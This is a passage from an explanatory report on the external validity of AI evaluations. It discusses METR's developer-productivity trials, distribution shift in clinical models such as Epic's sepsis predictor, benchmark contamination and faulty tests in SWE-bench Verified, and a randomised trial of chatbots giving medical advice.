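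An even earlier experiment was more misleading. Researchers hung similar comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb and found effects three to six times larger than those at Opower's first ten sites. Randomised trials can still be useful when their sites are unusual. Allcott found that trials at other sites gave better forecasts for a site than the cheaper method of comparing its own households before and after the letters, without a random control group.

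Medical trials can have the same problem. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck. They admitted only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the operation and low death rates. After the trials reported good results, use of the operation nearly doubled. Allcott cites Wennberg and colleagues (1998), who found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials and concluded that drugs might have been better for some patients there.

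Suppliers of AI tools probably find their first customers among hospitals that have good computer systems and enthusiastic doctors.

### Differences in gains by experience

The figures of 30% and 0% in the call-centre example are invented, but a large workplace study found a similar pattern. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents who had the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour on average. The less experienced and less skilled agents improved in speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled agents became a little faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

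A company with low staff turnover should therefore expect a smaller gain than 15%. The average gain will also change over time in a company that keeps its staff, because novices become experts.

Experience does not always have this effect, however. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated, from a trial with 96 software engineers at Google, that AI features reduced the time for a complex task by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. The engineers who were faster with AI were those who normally coded for more hours a day. Daily coding hours, years in a job and practice with AI tools could each change the effect of AI differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore asks researchers to specify whether their results apply to novices or experts, and to people who are new to AI or used to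 it.

### Experienced developers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of AI with highly experienced users. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, recruited 16 software developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects contained about 1.1 million lines of code.

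Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited generative AI for each task. When it was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Listing the tasks before the assignment mattered because AI can lead someone to produce more code without getting more of the needed work done. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and they completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each.

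Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Almost everyone had expected the opposite:

| | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

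The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times in both conditions. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, and doing the tasks barely changed their estimates of it.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was the developers' overconfidence in AI, which may have led them to use it when it did not help. Their knowledge of their projects also seems to have mattered, since the slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well and on tasks that required little reference material. The developers said AI performed worse in large, complex projects and lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and many of the accepted ones needed major changes.

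These findings help reconcile the trial with earlier studies. Developers in a study by Peng and colleagues (2023) were 56% faster with AI, but they were writing a very basic web server from scratch. A novice on a new project and a maintainer with five years' experience could get opposite results from the same tool. The comparisons within the METR trial are only suggestive, though, because the researchers had too little data to test so many subgroups reliably.

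Becker and colleagues warn against applying the 19% slowdown to most developers, to other projects or to later AI systems. The size of the slowdown is uncertain even for the 16 developers in the study, because the confidence interval comes close to zero and the winner's curse may have inflated the estimate.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Ten came from the original study, and 47 were new recruits from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and warns that the data are unreliable.

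| | First trial | Follow-up: returning developers | Follow-up: new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in task time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, so the change from +19% to −18% may be less dramatic than it looks. The new recruits worked on more small, new projects, yet their estimated speed-up was smaller, which does not fit neatly with the idea that AI helps more on such projects. The intervals overlap enough that this difference could be chance, and selection could also have affected the two groups differently.

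METR was mainly concerned about selection. By late 2025 more developers were using coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. A growing share did not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay, and some refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two.

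Leaving out a few tasks on which AI saves the most time can greatly lower the measured saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each without AI, and AI saves 5% of that time. The other two take twenty hours each without AI and two hours with it. AI reduces the total from 56 hours to about 19, a saving of 66%. If the developer submits only the eight short tasks, the experiment will measure a saving of 5%.

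METR judged that its estimate was probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. It noted that selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But as the example shows, a minority of tasks may account for most of the time saved. The lower pay probably also made selection worse. Some developers failed to complete tasks they had to do without AI, and one completed none of them. Others found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

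Some of this selection had already happened in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalled keeping some tasks out of the study because they seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and others because they were large, open-ended and hard to describe in advance. The +19% estimate may therefore also be too high for those developers' work as a whole.

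Reweighting cannot repair the follow-up, because the missing tasks have no counterparts in the data. A blogger called TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate how much the missing tasks might matter. The published data showed a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD assumed that half the developers and tasks were missing and that these resembled the high end of the data, which raised the overall figure to 20%. TFD deliberately made choices that favoured large speed-ups, and the estimate has no margin of error. The true figure could still be above 20%, because AI might have sped up the tasks that developers refused to submit more than any in the data.

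### METR's later measurements

METR believes, based largely on what participants said, that AI sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It has since tried other ways to measure the speedup, but each has its own selection problem.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders. The typical respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and respondents who used AI more reported larger gains, so the medians are too high if heavier users were more likely to reply. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew how badly the developers in the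 first trial had misjudged their own gains.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, was designed to avoid the refusals. Every participant had a randomly assigned AI model and worked on the same task, so nobody had to work without AI and nobody could hold back a task. The task was to make a program for further training of an AI model run faster. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot measured only the difference between two models on one task, so it cannot replace the earlier estimates of what AI adds to a developer's ordinary work.

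METR also spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic's staff build the tools they use and have access to unreleased versions, so they are even less typical of software developers in general than the maintainers in METR's first trial.

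## Inputs that differ from the test data

Even doctors who are typical of a tool's users can get worse results than those in a trial, because the records or photographs they give it differ from the ones used in the trial. A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. For instance, a hospital might test software on patients during a quiet summer and then rely on it during a flu epidemic.

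### Three kinds of distribution shift

Suppose a hospital uses software to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Let x be a patient's record, such as temperature, pulse and blood tests, and let y be the outcome, which is 1 if the patient develops sepsis and 0 if not. P(x, y) describes how often each combination of record and outcome occurs in the test data, and Q(x, y) describes the same for the patients in the hospital. A distribution shift means that P and Q differ. Either one can be split into two factors in two ways:

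P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x) = P(y) × P(x given y)

P(y given x) is the risk of sepsis for a patient with a particular record. P(x given y) is how common that record is among patients who develop sepsis, or among those who don't. The three standard kinds of shift each change one factor:

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of inputs | P(y given x) | The hospital opens a ward for older patients. Abnormal blood tests become more common, but each record carries the same risk as before. |
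| Label shift | P(y), the frequency of the outcome | P(x given y) | Sepsis becomes half as common, but patients who have it look the same as before. |
| Concept shift | P(y given x), the relation between input and outcome | Often P(x) | A new strain of bacteria makes a mild fever more dangerous than it used to be. |

A model that gave the correct risk for every possible record would still be right after a covariate shift, but real models tend to be less accurate on kinds of records that were rare in training. The hospital can detect this shift early by comparing new records with old ones. Analysts can correct for a label shift once they know how common sepsis now is. A concept shift is harder to handle because the new records may look just like the old ones, so the hospital may not notice it until it knows which patients developed sepsis. Using the software can itself cause a concept shift,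 for example when its warnings lead doctors to treat patients before sepsis develops.

Real deployments usually combine the three. A hospital that serves older patients may have different records, see more sepsis, and treat infections differently.

### More false alarms when the condition is rarer

A label shift can make a warning system much less useful even if the software works exactly as well as before. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis patients for whom the software raises an alarm, and specificity is the share of other patients for whom it stays silent. The share of alarms that are true also depends on how common sepsis is:

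share of true alarms = (sensitivity × frequency) / (sensitivity × frequency + (1 − specificity) × (1 − frequency))

Suppose the software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Its developer has put many sepsis cases in the test set to have enough of them to measure. For every 1,000 patients, the results are:

| Patients with sepsis | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
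|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%, the test set) | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50 (5%) | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 (1%) | 8 | 99 | 7% |

In the test, one alarm in three was false, but on a ward where 1% of patients develop sepsis, more than nine in ten are false. Nurses may start to ignore them. The hospital could raise the score that triggers an alarm, but the software would then miss more patients with sepsis.

The risk that the software reports for each patient needs adjusting too. If patients with a certain record have a 20% risk of sepsis in a hospital where 10% of patients develop it, patients with the same record have a risk of about 4% in a hospital where 2% do.

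### Shortcuts that also work in the test

Developers usually test a model by splitting one collection of data at random, training the model on one part and measuring its accuracy on the rest. This gives a good estimate of accuracy on future data from the same source, but it cannot reveal a fault that depends on a peculiarity of that source.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that Winkler and colleagues reported in 2019. A model for diagnosing skin lesions relied strongly on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink was an excellent clue in training, but a doctor who uses the model to help with a diagnosis in the clinic has not yet made that judgment, so there may be no ink. Researchers use the term shortcut learning for a model's reliance on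 a clue that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

A random split cannot expose such a shortcut because, as Mukundan and colleagues point out, it can leave the same artefact in both the training and test data. A model that ignored the ink could even score lower than one that relied on it, because the doctors who drew the marks may have known things that the photograph does not show, such as the patient's history.

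### Models with equal scores that behave differently

Removing the ink would not solve the whole problem. D'Amour and colleagues showed that a training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently on other data. They call such a procedure underspecified. The developer cannot tell from the score which model will work best in use, so the choice between them depends on arbitrary decisions made during training.

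They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. In its early days, the number of infected people grows at a rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. If cases grow at a rate of 0.1 a day, β could be 0.6 and D could be 2 (0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1), or β could be 0.2 and D could be 10 (0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1). Both pairs match the early data perfectly, but with the first, about 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second, about 15%. More data from the first weeks would not show which pair is right, but a medical study of how long patients stay infectious would.

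Modern neural networks have millions of adjustable numbers or more, which leaves much more room for such ties. D'Amour and colleagues measured the effect by training 50 copies of an image-recognition model, ResNet-50, on the same photographs with the same procedure. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the random choices in training, such as the starting values. The researchers tested all 50 on ImageNet, a widely used benchmark of labelled photographs, and on five harder sets of images. Four of these sets contained strongly distorted ImageNet photographs. The fifth, ObjectNet, consists of new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

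| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation among the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

All the averages fell, as expected after a distribution shift. The last column is the evidence for underspecification. The copies were almost equally accurate on the original photographs, but their accuracy on pixelated ones varied more than twenty times as much. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically differ by about 11 percentage points on pixelated images. A copy's score on the original photographs was at most weakly related to its score on the distorted ones, so picking the copy with the highest ImageNet score would have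 given a developer little or no extra accuracy on distorted photographs.

The seed mattered little in the table's results for ObjectNet, whose images are closer to what a camera might capture; the standard deviation there was only 0.2 points. The distortions were the strongest in the benchmark, and few users would give a model such damaged images.

In an experiment closer to real use, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting values. The copies' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies gave similar risk estimates for photographs from the familiar cameras but clearly different ones for photographs from the new type. Only 287 images came from the new type, but the researchers calculated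 that such a difference in variation would be unlikely to arise by chance.

They also trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. All the versions agreed with human judges about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some versions and only 0.3 in others. An employer choosing software to read job applications would care about this difference but could not see it in the standard score.

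When models score equally well on the test data, a developer can choose between them with a stress test, which measures accuracy on deliberately changed inputs or on separate groups of patients. Stress tests only help with conditions the developer can foresee, such as an unfamiliar camera or a known shortcut.

### Diabetic eye screening in Thai clinics

In Thailand, where nurses at local clinics photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, Google's eye-disease software received images unlike those in earlier testing. An earlier study, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), had tested an algorithm on 25,326 images from the national screening programme, all of them "gradable", meaning clear enough to judge. The test therefore couldn't show what would happen when a nurse took a photograph that was too dark or blurred.

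In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the software. They found that it required better images than clinics with few resources could supply. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to come back, although some could not easily take another day off work. Over slow internet connections, each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, which limited how many people a clinic could screen in a day.

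These problems did not mean the software was bad at recognising the disease. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured its accuracy on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The software gave its result during the visit, and a regional retina specialist then checked every image as a precaution. A separate panel of specialists decided the correct answer.

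| | Software | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sight-threatening disease correctly identified | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Patients without it correctly identified | 95.4% | 95.5% |

The software found significantly more of the serious cases, with about the same rate of false alarms. Its ability to read photographs had carried over from the laboratory to the clinic. A review in Retinal Physician also reports that the software matched specialists in Thailand, but that it rejected between 8% and 39% of images for poor quality.

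The effect of deployment depends on both how many images the software rejects and how much disease it finds in the rest. Suppose 100 patients have sight-threatening disease, and the software rejects the images of 20 of them. If it detects the disease in 91% of the other 80, it finds about 73 of the 100 patients at the first appointment, but a test that leaves out unreadable photographs would give a detection rate of 91%. The 20 patients whose images were rejected need a second appointment, and those who can't attend may go untreated.

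Rejecting an image is still safer than guessing, because the clinic then knows that the patient needs another examination. A developer can lower the quality threshold to reject fewer images, but the software would probably make more mistakes. Better lighting would avoid this trade-off. The software remained in use after these studies, and Google has since reported that its model supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide.

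### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US company that supplies hospitals with electronic health records, released a sepsis warning model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers use the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well such a model ranks patients. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

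Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, using data from three sites. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. The model also missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and often gave false alarms (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

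Epic disputed the study, and the two sides had measured different things. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected that the company had identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Some of the drop from Epic's figure to 0.63 may come from a different definition of sepsis rather than from different patients. The consequence for a hospital is similar either way, because it wants warnings of the illness, not of a billing code.

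Later studies confirmed that the first version usually did worse than Epic had reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65. Chance could explain almost none of the variation between the results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC in individual external studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. The model performed as well as Epic had reported at some hospitals, but a hospital could not know whether it was one of them without checking the model on its own patients.

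Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, using scores that the software had produced during ordinary care. In this independent test, the AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, this time close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The first version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients.

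One of several possible reasons the researchers give for the first version's poor results is that it used antibiotic orders as a clue. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a warning based on the order comes too late to be much use. The new version also let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients, and all four health systems did so. This reduces the difference between the training data and the data in use, but the good results do not apply to a hospital that installs the model without adjusting it.

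Even after local adjustment, performance varied between the four health systems. For the comparison, the researchers set the alarm threshold in each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Specificity | Share of alarms that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
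| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

Sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth, but a larger share of its alarms were true than at Michigan. If MetroHealth had differed from Michigan only in its sepsis rate, with the same 83% specificity, about 6% of its alarms would have been true. The patients also differed. At MetroHealth and Emory, most sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and the researchers think these are easier to detect than cases that develop during a long, complicated stay. A hospital therefore cannot predict its false alarms just by putting its own sepsis rate into the formula.

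The alarms were still a burden, since staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. The study excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour, between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, so the true performance across all patients was somewhat worse than the AUC suggests. Despite the second version's better results, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first in August 2025.

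### Rankings on old and new test data

The second version of Epic's model outperformed the first in all four health systems, but each version's AUC varied from one system to another. The most influential evidence for this pattern comes from image recognition. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took 10,000 photographs uploaded to the same website at around the same time as the originals, and hired workers through the same online service to check the labels with the same instructions.

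Every model did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 83% to 72%, which wiped out about five years of progress in the field. But the order of the models barely changed, and the old accuracy predicted the new one closely:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model with 80% on the old test would get about 69% on the new one, and a model with 70% would get about 57%. The 10-point lead grew to about 11 points. The researchers also rebuilt the test set for CIFAR-10, an older benchmark of small images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points, and a one-point lead on the old test became about 1.7 points on the new one.

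To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

drop in accuracy = overfitting to the old test set + difference between the old and new images + chance

Chance could explain only about one point of the drop, because the new test had 10,000 images. Overfitting did not seem to explain the rest. For almost a decade, researchers had adjusted their models and kept the changes that raised the score, which could have fitted the models to the particular photographs in the original test. The newest models had benefited most from this process, so overfitting should have made them lose the most, but they lost less than the older ones. The researchers who ran the new test concluded that its photographs were slightly harder, and they could almost exactly recover the original scores by choosing only the easiest ones. Small differences in how workers selected the photographs had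 apparently lowered the models' scores by more than ten points.

This result is the main evidence against the claim that benchmarks are worthless for predicting performance in use. A buyer choosing between two models may be able to rely on their benchmark ranking, even if both will do worse than advertised, but has to test a model on local data to find out whether it will make fewer than one mistake in ten.

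The result fits with that of D'Amour and colleagues because Recht and colleagues compared models whose accuracy ranged from 21% to 83%, whereas the 50 copies of ResNet-50 were within a fraction of a point of one another. A benchmark can be used to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to rank models with nearly equal scores. Even in the ImageNet retest, the models that had ranked first and fourth, with 82.9% and 82.5%, both scored 72.2% on the new photographs.

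For old and new scores to be closely related, all the models must also have had similar exposure to the test beforehand. The image models were trained on one set of photographs and tested on a separate set. Modern language models train on huge collections of internet text, which may include the test itself.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data included test questions or their answers. A contaminated model may get full marks without being able to solve a new problem, like a student who has seen the exam beforehand. Contamination can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A can solve 75 of 100 new programming problems and model B can solve 70. If B has memorised the published answers to 10 of the 30 problems it would otherwise fail, it scores 80 on the benchmark and overtakes A, even though A is still better on a company's private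 code.

SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, was especially exposed to this risk. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects whose code, bug reports and fixes are all public. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and must fix the code itself. Hidden automatic tests then check whether the model's fix works and whether it broke anything else in the program. Developers widely used the score to show how good their new models were at programming.

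OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had created in 2024. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. At least six experienced engineers examined each of 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts.

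They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems, or about 82. In 49 of them, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One test, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The remaining 7 had other faults. The engineers had examined only problems that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without such knowledge would be about 84%.

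OpenAI then noticed that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the setting was introduced in about version 4.1 of the software, which appears in the project's release notes. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months, though the model may not have solved all of them from memory.

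To see whether other companies' models had the same problem, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models about each task, with up to 15 attempts to draw out details. GPT-5.2 reproduced the correction for one task from a fragment of its description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 identified the exact file and reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its correction from the identification number alone. A second model checked that GPT-5 had not given away the answers, and people reviewed the published examples.

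The audit is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI adds that models with such exposure were more likely to succeed, but the audit does not include an estimate of how many points each model gained or how the ranking would change without the contaminated problems. If all the leading models gained about equally, the ranking could stay the same even though the scores are too high. The ranking is less certain to hold than it was for the image models of 2019, because companies choose their training data separately and may have included the answers to different problems.

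The faulty tests lowered the scores of capable models by rejecting correct repairs, while contamination raised scores by helping models pass those same tests from memorised details. A model could gain points by remembering an arbitrary function name, which would not help anyone with new code. The research institute Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The same questioning produced fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete correction. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are also broken. Writing new problems and keeping them private prevents models from memorising the answers, but someone still has to check that the tests accept every correct solution.

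## Test scores that do not carry over to people's results

Even a benchmark with fair tests and no leaked answers measures only how a model answers a complete, well-written question. In most products, a person writes the question and decides what to do with the answer. A hospital or school that buys the product cares about the result that person gets.

### From an answer to an outcome

Suppose people with chest pain that needs hospital treatment ask a chatbot what to do. Each person has to mention the symptoms that matter, and the chatbot has to recommend the hospital. The person then has to understand the advice, judge it to be right, and go. The chance that the chatbot gets someone to hospital is the product of five probabilities, each of which counts only the cases that passed the earlier steps:

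success through the chatbot = P(enough information) × P(right answer) × P(understood) × P(believed) × P(acted on)

With invented figures for 1,000 people, the result is:

| Step | Share that pass | People left |
|---|---|---|
| The person gives enough information | 70% | 700 |
| The chatbot gives the right advice | 95% | 665 |
| The person understands it | 90% | 599 |
| The person believes it | 80% | 479 |
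| The person goes to hospital | 85% | 407 |

A developer who tests the model on complete case descriptions will report 95% accuracy, but the advice gets only 41% of these people to hospital. Raising the model's accuracy to 99% would raise that share only to 42%. If the chatbot asked better questions, so that 90% of people gave enough information, the share would rise to 52%.

The 41% is not a treatment effect, because it leaves out people who go to hospital even though the conversation failed. If a quarter of the other 593 people do so, about 56% of all the chatbot's users go. If 60% of similar people would have gone after an ordinary web search, the treatment effect is about −4 percentage points, even though the model is right 95% of the time.

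### Medical advice from chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), a team led from Oxford, measured several of these losses in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They ran a randomised controlled trial with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Each participant read up to two scenarios, chose one of five courses of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions, and a participant's answer counted as correct if it named at least one.

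The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each had a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

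| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did significantly better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one, which implies a success rate somewhat under one half. Chatbot users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

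On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in about 69% of conversations with participants. About half of those correct suggestions did not appear in the participants' final answers.

To find out why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, participants left necessary information out of their first message, and they mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models made mistakes too. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

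Participants also had trouble judging the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 39% of these were relevant, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

Two tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did when using them. In several cases, models scored above 80% while participants succeeded less than 20% of the time. The researchers then replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61%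 of cases, far more often than the real participants, and did poorly on different scenarios.

The participants were not ill, and each scenario gave them the relevant facts in writing. Real patients have to notice their own symptoms, which may be harder, but they may also put more effort into the conversation. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that some of a model's performance is lost when people use it, but the loss could be larger or smaller among real patients.

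### Newer models and trained users

The models date from 2024 and are now well behind the best. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether people would get better results with them. More medical knowledge could do little to help models name conditions, because they already succeeded in 95% of cases when they had all the facts. It could help more with choosing a course of action, where they were right only 56% of the time. A newer model could also reduce the other losses if it asked for missing symptoms or gave one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities.

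The participants also had no medical training, and users who have it can benefit greatly. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised controlled trial with 68 students. Those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% in the control group. On one case, 85.3% of the students with the model were right and none of the others were. Medical students are more likely than patients to know which findings matter and to recognise a sensible diagnosis.

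Training does not always close the gap, however. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and another in which AI did not help radiologists read chest X-rays. In both studies, the AI did better alone than the professionals did with its help.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a small study, suggests that patients may still find it hard to judge advice from newer models. Ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences in quality between the models, but the laypeople rated all three favourably and about equally. For ChatGPT, the answers physicians rated more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Fifteen raters are too few to settle the matter, and they did not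 have to make any decisions. Repeating the Oxford trial with current models would test the objection much better.

### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

The same question matters for safety, because a language model that knows a lot of virology might help a novice make a dangerous virus. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical laboratory problems, the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. This result does not show what a novice could do with the model's help, so two research teams tested novices directly, with models of about the same generation.

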